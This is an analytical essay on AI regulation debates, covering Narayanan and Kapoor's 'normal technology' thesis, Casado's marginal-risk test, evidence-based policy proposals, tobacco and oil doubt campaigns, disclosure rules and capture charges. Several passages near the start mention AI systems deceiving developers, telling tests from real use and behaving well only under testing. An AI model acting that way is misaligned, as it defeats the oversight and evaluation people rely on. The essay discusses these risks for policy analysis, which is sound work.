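In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, whose effects arrive slowly because companies and public bodies have to change how they work. The word "normal" has caused confusion, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

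The Knight essay also defines speculative risk more narrowly than most people in the debate do, as a risk that may truly be zero and where further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because whether it will happen is still undetermined and no measurement will settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's or user's intent and causes a disaster, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

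A speculative risk in this sense can still be serious enough to investigate urgently, as the asteroid was. Unlike people studying AI risk, though, astronomers knew which measurements would answer their question.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophic misalignment mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do it. They reply that a system that takes orders so literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible, for example, might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

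This works well against a system that fails openly, but less well against one that behaves during testing and misbehaves once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to improve detection, helped by developers' ability to examine a model's internals. That expectation is itself a forecast, and models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which counts against it.

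An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes the historical comparison. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, since effects that start slowly can speed up later, but it doesn't show that they will. The argument that the risk is too speculative also doesn't apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, as a legal scholar's review for Jotwell points out, so a legislator can't use it as a general case against AI regulation.

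### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation. By nonproliferation they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so restricting the model would either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings work whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly concentrate on screening orders for genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances.

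They think most resilience policies, including research funding, disclosure requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also want governments to encourage open models and wide access to AI, though they admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and staying ready to change course. But encouraging open models fits badly with their own rule that policies should do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

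In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but argued that its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking, and they argue that it needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

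In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so misuse could arrive much faster than economic change. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. The second concession weakens their practical case, because a legislator may be choosing between a restriction that could pass and a resilience programme that nobody will fund. They respond that restrictions gain a few months at most, since open-weight models soon catch up, so the work on resilience has to happen anyway.

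### Casado's marginal-risk test

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), who invests in computing infrastructure for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. The firm has adopted the idea and, in the federal roadmap described in its *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, asks that any new AI law be evidence-based and clearly define the marginal risks.

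Suppose a criminal gang wants to break into a hospital's computers. Without AI, it can already look up known flaws, download attack software and run automated tools that search for new flaws. To measure what a model adds, an evaluator could give one group of testers these tools and another group the same tools plus the model, then let both attack copies of the hospital's system. If 4 in 100 attempts succeed without the model and 5 in 100 with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point per attempt. The original 4% is a problem for ordinary computer crime policy. If the model raised the figure to 40 in 100, existing rules would probably not be enough.

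The evaluator would also have to consider the defenders. If the hospital first used the same model to find and repair its flaws, perhaps only 3% of attacks would succeed, and the model would have made the hospital safer. There is some precedent for this. The 2026 Knight essay notes that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, are freely available, and became a core part of defence. But the number of attackers matters too. If a model let ten times as many people try, there would be ten times as many break-ins even if the success rate stayed at 4%.

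Casado's wording makes the test harder to pass than this example suggests. He defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". A model that caused ten times as many ordinary hospital break-ins might not qualify, because break-ins are not a new class of risk.

He supports his scepticism by citing past warnings of harm that mostly did not come true. Many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing that year's US presidential election. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of imminent harm, but it is weaker evidence about later models. Casper and colleagues point out that engineers grew complacent after the space shuttle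 Challenger launched successfully nine times, and its crew died on the tenth launch.

Marginal risk also changes whenever models improve, so each measurement soon goes out of date. In December 2024 Casado could write that the discussion still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A legislature that waited for that measurement would have been regulating a model that already existed. As Casper and colleagues note, any estimate of future marginal risk is partly speculative.

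Casado answers that computer policy has adapted before. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were a new threat, and governments and companies changed their practices in response. The worms caused billions of dollars of damage in the meantime. Learning from the first disaster is reasonable if people can recover from it, but those who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that they could.

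At a conference in December 2024, Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he should be a voice in the conversation but not drive it (Fortune, 2024).

### A high standard for highly committal policy

Casado appeared there with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist. She was one of the seventeen researchers who had asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), published five days before Newsom's veto. The researchers feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also complained that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in American and European rules.

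Unlike Casado, they expected much riskier models soon. They wanted research on marginal risk, more transparency, possibly a register of capable models, and an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. Their most useful idea was a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will help novices make a pathogen could still agree on what to do if a controlled trial showed that it did.

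They didn't say how much evidence is enough or which policies count as highly committal, which weakens their proposal. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague". The first milestone, for example, was a taxonomy of risks, but a public database that arguably provided one already existed. Fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theoretical forecasts. The evidence for some AI risks might satisfy economic policymakers today but never satisfy health officials. Without a stated threshold, an opponent of regulation can always reply that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

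In July 2025 all seventeen authors and three new colleagues published a revised proposal. It left out the line about highly committal policy and put more emphasis on rules that produce evidence. They wanted governments to make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harm after release, and to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

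This brought them close to their critics. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is also a reason to adopt process regulation, such as documentation and incident reports, because this supplies the missing information. By 2025 the two groups disagreed less about disclosure than their earlier papers suggest. The revised proposal still left the question of which findings should trigger which restrictions to future work.

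### The costs of acting on weak evidence

People who hold this position expect bad AI rules to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about concentrated power. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many services will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through the many Windows computers of the 2000s. Few outsiders would have the access needed to study the models' safety. Governments would also gain lasting control over what people may publish. As a warning, the 2026 Knight essay cites a 1995 US Senate bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe on the internet how to make a bomb, whatever the writer's purpose.

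Casado stresses lost benefits, such as safer cars and better medical diagnosis, and suggests that investing heavily in AI might be the best policy for human welfare. Regulation could also weaken security, because a restriction that stops models from finding software flaws also takes that tool away from defenders.

Rules might also address the wrong danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. They worry that central control meant to contain a superintelligence would worsen these problems by giving more power to governments and a few companies.

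The harm done by restrictions is uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions, and that even the direction of a policy's effects may be unclear. They can cite historical cases, but so can people who worry about new technologies. The harm comes mainly from licences and bans. Disclosure rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor support, would cause little of it, so their argument applies much more strongly to SB 1047's clause against dangerous releases than to most of the bill's other duties.

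Opponents of regulation argue that restrictions tend to grow. If each one gains only a few months, a government that relies on them will soon want stricter ones, so opponents ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, and it is also fair for supporters to ask what evidence opponents would accept as justifying a restriction.

### What would change their minds

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that STABL, a new research organisation, will look for early warnings of this. In their first tests,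 which they plan to repeat regularly with better models, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced on open-ended research questions.

This makes part of their position easier to check than it was in 2024. If AI agents began to do such research well, there would be much less reason to expect gradual change. Governments would still have to choose between restricting the models and strengthening society's defences, probably with less time to do either.

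## The case that demands for proof are a delaying tactic

Narayanan, Casado and others say that requiring stronger evidence before governments restrict AI is ordinary careful policymaking. Many safety advocates are suspicious because they fear that AI companies and their allies are doing the same thing as cigarette makers, who kept asking for more research long after they had privately accepted that smoking kills. Oil companies later did something similar with climate change.

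Calling demands for proof a delaying tactic is a charge about motives, which are hard to prove. Casper and colleagues make the charge cautiously. They also argue that a government that waits for evidence before making any rules may never get that evidence. This argument would hold even if everyone who asks for evidence were sincere.

### How the tobacco companies did it

In 1953 researchers in New York showed that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused fatal cancers. Farnam Street's *Merchants Of Doubt* describes the tobacco industry's response, reprinting passages from the book of the same name by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. On December 15 the presidents of four large tobacco companies met John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel. They and two other companies agreed to persuade the public that there was "no sound scientific basis for the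 charges". At first they meant only to spread information they already had, but Hill told them to pay for new research too and to put the word "research" in their committee's name. He concluded that "scientific doubts must remain".

The companies took his advice. Through their Tobacco Industry Research Committee, they funded studies that might weaken the evidence linking smoking to cancer. They also sent pamphlets to doctors and politicians, and pressed editors to present "both sides". They emphasized whatever scientists couldn't yet explain, such as why some smokers get lung cancer and others don't. That was a real gap in knowledge, but it had little to do with whether smoking was dangerous, since scientists can know that smoking raises the risk of cancer without knowing which smokers will get it.

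According to Oreskes and Conway, tobacco executives privately acknowledged the evidence by the late 1950s. *Conspiring to Fight Science* traces a 1969 proposal to the records of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its writer called doubt "our product" and "the means of establishing a controversy".

The tobacco industry's campaign delayed regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Federal regulation began only in 1966, with a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning. They also offered voluntary limits on their marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for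 a large British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew these agreements didn't work and used them to avoid binding laws.

Much of this came out through lawsuits. In a 1998 settlement with the states, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the industry had conspired for over fifty years to deceive the public. According to CNN's *Judge rules against Big Tobacco* (2006), she wrote that the companies still did not admit effects "which they recognized internally decades ago". Philip Morris replied that the law and the evidence did not support much of her decision. In 2009 an appeals court upheld part of the ruling and vacated part, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

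Kessler could compare the companies' public statements with their internal documents, so she did not have to infer their motives from their requests for more research.

### What the oil companies knew

The fossil-fuel case is closer to AI, because most of the harm still lay in the future when the companies began to play it down. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that rising carbon dioxide levels could warm the planet and melt the ice caps, and that a 25% rise by 2000 was realistic. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In public, the company called such projections uncertain or speculative.

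Early in 1980 an engineer, John Laurmann, warned a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that recommended more fossil fuel and played down climate change. Oreskes and Conway found that some of the scientists who had cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco later cast doubt on global warming. These scientists had been prominent researchers, but they did almost no original research on the questions they disputed.

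Bommasani and colleagues call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive" in one passage and the consequences it described "speculative yet potentially irreversible" in another. "Speculative" seems more accurate for a forecast made in 1968. The companies still deceived the public by claiming that less was known than they had told one another. So a company can manufacture doubt about a forecast as well as about a harm that doctors have already counted. An AI company could do the same if it privately thought the danger was better established than it admitted.

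### The same words in 2024

Casper and colleagues quote three statements without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. A cancer doctor, speaking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer, writing about the climate in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The statement about AI is from a letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom. They allowed that the risks might justify a precaution, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

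Most readers would struggle to tell the statements apart, but the circumstances were different. The doctor's statement looks bad today because the Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer the year before. In August 2024 nobody had comparable findings about mass deaths from AI. Casper and colleagues also took their older examples from disputes that the doubters lost. Similar statements that people made about dangers that came to little would look wise today.

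Casper and colleagues also cite as evidence the undisclosed company ties of five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs that new rules might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but still didn't say which. The omission is weak evidence of stalling, because two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped produce the California report, which recounts the tobacco story at length and calls for more disclosure from AI companies. Rishi Bommasani, the proposal's first author, was also a lead writer of the report.

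Casper and colleagues themselves warn against a "one-dimensional view" of people who call for evidence, and they thank Bommasani for discussions of their paper.

### Do companies supply evidence themselves?

A company that sincerely wants policy to rest on evidence might be expected to offer evidence when a government asks for it. Tran and colleagues looked for citations in public comments on 40 federal dockets. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped very short ones, mass-campaign letters and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. When they checked it against 101 comments they had marked by hand, it had found 81% to 90% of the citations, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong.

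They then compared six kinds of commenter, using a statistical model that held the length of the comment constant:

| Commenter | Citations relative to businesses | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | about 10 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | about 9 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | about 9 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | about 7 |
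| Businesses | 1.00 | about 4 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | between 2 and 3 |

The gap was wider for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited them more than three times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues write that this pattern "conflicts deeply" with companies' calls for evidence-based policymaking, and describe those calls as a potential delay tactic.

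The citation figures contradict the idea that industry is the side that brings the data, but they are much less useful for judging good or bad faith. The 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, and Tran and colleagues didn't check whether the companies that cited little were the same ones that had called for evidence. They based their remark about delay on the paper by Casper and colleagues, not on their own measurements. A company describing its own product may have little to cite, and may leave the legal argument to its trade association. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

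A company that opposes a rule may also believe that the rule's supporters should produce the evidence. This position is consistent until the company makes factual claims of its own, such as that the rule will drive startups abroad. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations, so we can't tell from their data how often companies made such claims without support. They mention an earlier study of comments on federal tobacco rules that did sort commenters by position and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or that had conflicts of interest.

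Contrary to the suspicion of industry, Tran and colleagues found no reliable evidence that businesses cite their own work more than others do. They had expected a difference because food companies have done this in public health consultations. They also found little sign that companies use comments to swamp regulators. A critic who would have taken many citations as an attempt to swamp regulators can't also treat a small number as proof of stalling.

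### Where the tobacco comparison fails

Doctors could count the deaths from smoking, but people who warn of an AI catastrophe are forecasting something nobody has observed. The oil precedent is more helpful, but climate scientists had a physical theory and could check its predictions against measured temperatures. Researchers have no comparable model of how people might lose control of an AI system. Anyone who said in 1965 that the case against smoking was unproven was ignoring the data, whereas someone who says this about AI catastrophe may be describing the state of the field.

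The tobacco companies also knew privately that smoking was harmful. AI companies may be about as unsure as everyone else, in which case their public doubt is convenient but honest. Casper and colleagues cite no internal document in which an AI company acknowledges a danger that it denies in public.

But the missing document proves little, because companies have learned not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, which Ford lost after its staff had put risks in writing. A developer worried about lawsuits could avoid creating an incriminating memo by never looking closely at the danger.

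Some AI companies publicise the danger of their products, whereas cigarette makers spent decades denying theirs. Bommasani and colleagues list several examples from 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that a model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. It is hard to accuse these companies of hiding the whole subject, but they could still be hiding parts of it, since major developers averaged 31% for openness about safety measures in a 2024 index.

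The companies that warn about AI are often not the ones that ask for proof. In 1953 six tobacco companies adopted a single plan. In the fight over SB 1047, by contrast, Anthropic ended up cautiously favourable while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected. Anyone alleging manufactured doubt therefore has to name a company and say what it knew.

AI companies' voluntary safety commitments resemble the tobacco industry's voluntary codes on the surface. The tobacco companies thought their codes were useless, and nobody has shown that AI companies think the same of their commitments. But outsiders couldn't tell at the time what the tobacco companies thought, so the precedent is a good reason not to accept a promise as a substitute for a law.

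Many people who ask for evidence, including most of the seventeen authors, have no known stake in delay. The tobacco dispute had sincere sceptics too, and the industry used them. Oreskes and Conway describe how the industry exploited the honesty of scientists, who would not claim to know everything about smoking and cancer. An honest sceptic of AI risk can likewise be useful to a company that wants no rules. This doesn't make the sceptic wrong, but it gives sceptics a reason to say which rules their doubts do not count against.

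### What the existing evidence leaves out

Even if everyone who asks for evidence is sincere, Casper and colleagues would still object to basing policy only on existing evidence, because they think it is biased. They point out that companies disclose selectively, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, and that the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about the risk of an unprecedented one. They also describe several other sources of bias.

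Some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and train out openly prejudiced statements, but models trained this way still associate different groups of people with different words and ideas. Researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, but one study found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. Researchers also tend to study what they know. Most work in a few countries, so they may think of fairness in terms of race and gender and overlook caste, which matters greatly in India.

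Money and professional culture may have an effect too. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Another study found that a large majority of computer-science academics had worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

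Casper and colleagues conclude that the field will tend to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. This is plausible, but they don't establish it. Company money gives researchers a motive for bias, but that doesn't show they gave in to it, and researchers who write about performance aren't denying that harm exists. There is also pressure in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who fear extinction are more likely to study it. The examples about prejudice and caste concern present harms. They show that researchers can miss something, but where evidence is missing, there could be a small risk as easily as a catastrophic one.

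The argument is stronger as a reason to obtain the missing evidence. If most of that evidence is inside companies, more academic research won't supply it, and someone has to make the companies disclose it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation but not process regulation, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making companies report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule that the packet must list the nutrients is process regulation.

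A rule might require developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Computing is a poor guide to danger, so the rule would catch some harmless models. Banning their release would be a serious mistake, but requiring a form would only waste some of the companies' time, and the government would learn who is building what.

They propose fifteen measures of this kind:

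- Governments would set up AI institutes to study risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register frontier models and document each one's intended use and scale, their security measures, their computing resources and any shutdown procedures.
- Developers would assess the risks themselves, have an independent party do so too, publish a plan to reduce the risks, and report on a model's effects after release.
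- The public would see redacted versions of these documents, regulators would see full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's papers with those of its competitors.
- Developers would report serious incidents and label AI-generated content, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

None of the measures depends on a catastrophe being likely, or even possible, so they are hard to attack as a response to speculative risk. The documents would also change companies' incentive to keep quiet, since they could no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down.

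Casper and colleagues counted how many of fifteen policies for gathering evidence about AI each government had fully in place in February 2025. The European Union had nine, and China and South Korea had three each. The United States, Britain and Canada each had one, a government AI institute. No jurisdiction they examined let courts compare developers' documents, as SB 1047 would have. In most of these places, a government that refused to act without evidence was also not requiring companies to provide it.

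They answer the complaint that the measures would burden developers by arguing that process rules cost much less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but a weaker one for smaller developers that have made no such commitment. They also call the cost of needless paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI, but a sceptic disputes the size of those risks. Comparing the paperwork with the cost of training would be more persuasive, because a few reports are a small expense for a company that spends $100 million on one model.

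The other objection is that reporting rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens, but reply that it would be because lawmakers found the reports persuasive, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses. That is right in principle, but a legislature might overreact to one alarming report, and people who fear this have some reason to want a law's limits settled in advance.

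They say less about whether the documents would be any good. A company's lawyers could write a risk assessment that reveals almost nothing, and without a reliable test for a dangerous ability, even an honest assessment may not reveal much. Lofgren made a similar complaint about SB 1047. The independent assessments and the comparisons in court are meant to deal with empty documents, but they also most resemble substantive regulation. Requiring a developer to wait for an outside assessor, for example, can delay a model's release.

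### California's use of the precedents

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for advice on AI rules. Their working group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended no particular bill. Much of its historical chapter is about tobacco and oil. From these cases, Bommasani and colleagues conclude in the report that when only a company knows the risks of its product, governments should require disclosure and have outsiders check it, an approach they call "trust but verify".

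Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that evidence must mean harm that has already happened. They argue, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But physicists have a theory of nuclear weapons, while the report concedes that the science of testing AI is immature. It therefore also counts simulations, tests designed to make a model misbehave, and historical comparisons as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lower standard than medicine uses.

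The most useful precedent that Bommasani and colleagues offer may be the early internet, where nobody had to manufacture doubt to cause delay. By the 1970s researchers were warning that computer systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained and were very hard to remove by the time businesses depended on the network. Casado cites internet worms as proof that computer policy adapts to new threats. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the Morris worm shows policy adapting too late, after an insecure design had become permanent. If they are right, delay can do harm even when everyone asking for it is honest.

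They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. They note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, but add that only time will show whether the companies live up to them. They also point out that people can choose not to smoke but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. This strengthens the case for AI rules, because the usual defence of a risky product is that its users chose it.

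The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Some said that AI companies were more cooperative about safety than tobacco and oil companies had been. Others complained that the draft mostly used cases in which regulation succeeded and left out the failures. The second criticism is more damaging, because a reader who sees only warnings that came true will overrate the next one. The final report kept its main cases and added shorter ones on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, which were also successes. Its recommendations depend less on the choice of cases than its rhetoric does, because disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection would be a fairly small burden if the alarm turned out to be false.

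The report also recommended, as Casado had, that policymakers centre their decisions on marginal risk, and it called for rules that would produce the evidence to measure it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law.

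## The case that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them

While safety advocates suspect some companies of exaggerating doubt to avoid regulation, other critics, on the right and the left, suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger for profit. This suspicion is hard to dispel because a company can't prove it has described a risk fairly when nobody can measure that risk.

Critics often conflate three charges: that a warning advertises the product, that it distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that it wins rules that shut out rivals. A warning works as advertising only if buyers or investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and aren't scared off. It distracts people only if fear of extinction reduces the concern they would otherwise have about present harms. It shuts out rivals only if officials believe it and respond with a rule that costs rivals more than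 it costs the company that wanted it. A company interested only in advertising would have no reason to ask for rules, so evidence for one charge can count against another.

### Danger as advertising

The journalist Brian Merchant argued in a Los Angeles Times column in March 2023 that frightening talk about AI was good marketing for the startups selling it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a blog post defending the companies' sincerity, summarizes this theory as the claim that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be able to help with office work.

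Critics said much the same when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026. According to ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, some called the secrecy a "marketing gimmick" that used security as a pretext for not sharing the model. Epoch AI found a jump in hacking ability, so marketing probably wasn't the only reason for the restriction, but Epoch's results were mixed enough that it may have been part of it.

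The investor Gavin Baker thinks the warnings are bad for business. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker blamed Amodei in August for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres around the country. Amodei replied that the dislike came mainly from a lack of trust, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Baker's complaint doesn't refute the advertising theory, because a warning could alienate voters and still impress a bank's technology department, but it does show that such advertising would also hurt the companies.

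Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". In the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than in private. Someone using fear to sell a product would do the opposite. Coxon is only one witness, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was describing conversations he had heard.

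The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a subtler version of the charge against safety research itself. It argues that alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, has mostly become the familiar work of "building a product that people will pay for". This is partly true, since an assistant that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't. But it doesn't show that the dangers are invented, since good brakes also help sell cars and crashes are a real danger.

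### Distraction from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, responded publicly a few days later. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, and the concentration of power.

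These researchers wanted regulation that would make companies label synthetic content, document their training data, and answer for what their products do. Their complaint fits a plausible commercial motive, because companies can be sued or fined now for present harms but not for an extinction they predict for 2035.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the part of this theory that concerns the public, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, then said how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

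This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry, but weaker evidence about institutions, where some resources are fixed. A newspaper has only one front page, and a hearing on extinction takes up an afternoon that the committee could have spent on discrimination. Even for institutions, California in 2024 gives the distraction theory little support, since SB 1047 didn't stop legislators from working on bills about present harms. Warnings of catastrophe could still distract a less active legislature, or the people who award research grants.

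### Licences, Baptists and bootleggers

The charge of regulatory capture became prominent after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Licensing is the traditional instrument of capture, as the history of American aviation shows, and the head of the leading company was recommending it for his own industry. Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. Critics gave this assurance little weight, because a successful startup would eventually cross the threshold and need a licence from an agency its largest competitor had helped to design.

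Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the charge in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported these laws because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, while illegal sellers, or bootleggers, profited because the laws closed down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI. The bootleggers, who he thought usually get what they want, are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from startups and open source.

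Andreessen's comparison to Baptists and bootleggers allows that some people who warn of catastrophe mean what they say, so it is more careful than a general accusation of lying. It also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol did a great deal of harm, regardless of what bootleggers earned from Prohibition. Andreessen's case against regulation depends heavily on a separate argument in the essay, that AI won't kill anyone because it has no desires. If he were wrong about the danger, the bootleggers' profits would be a reason to write a better law.

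Two prominent researchers made this charge in October 2023, shortly before governments met at Bletchley Park. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of massive corporate lobbying. Meta gave away the weights of its models and stood to lose if governments restricted the practice, so LeCun's position was no more disinterested than theirs.

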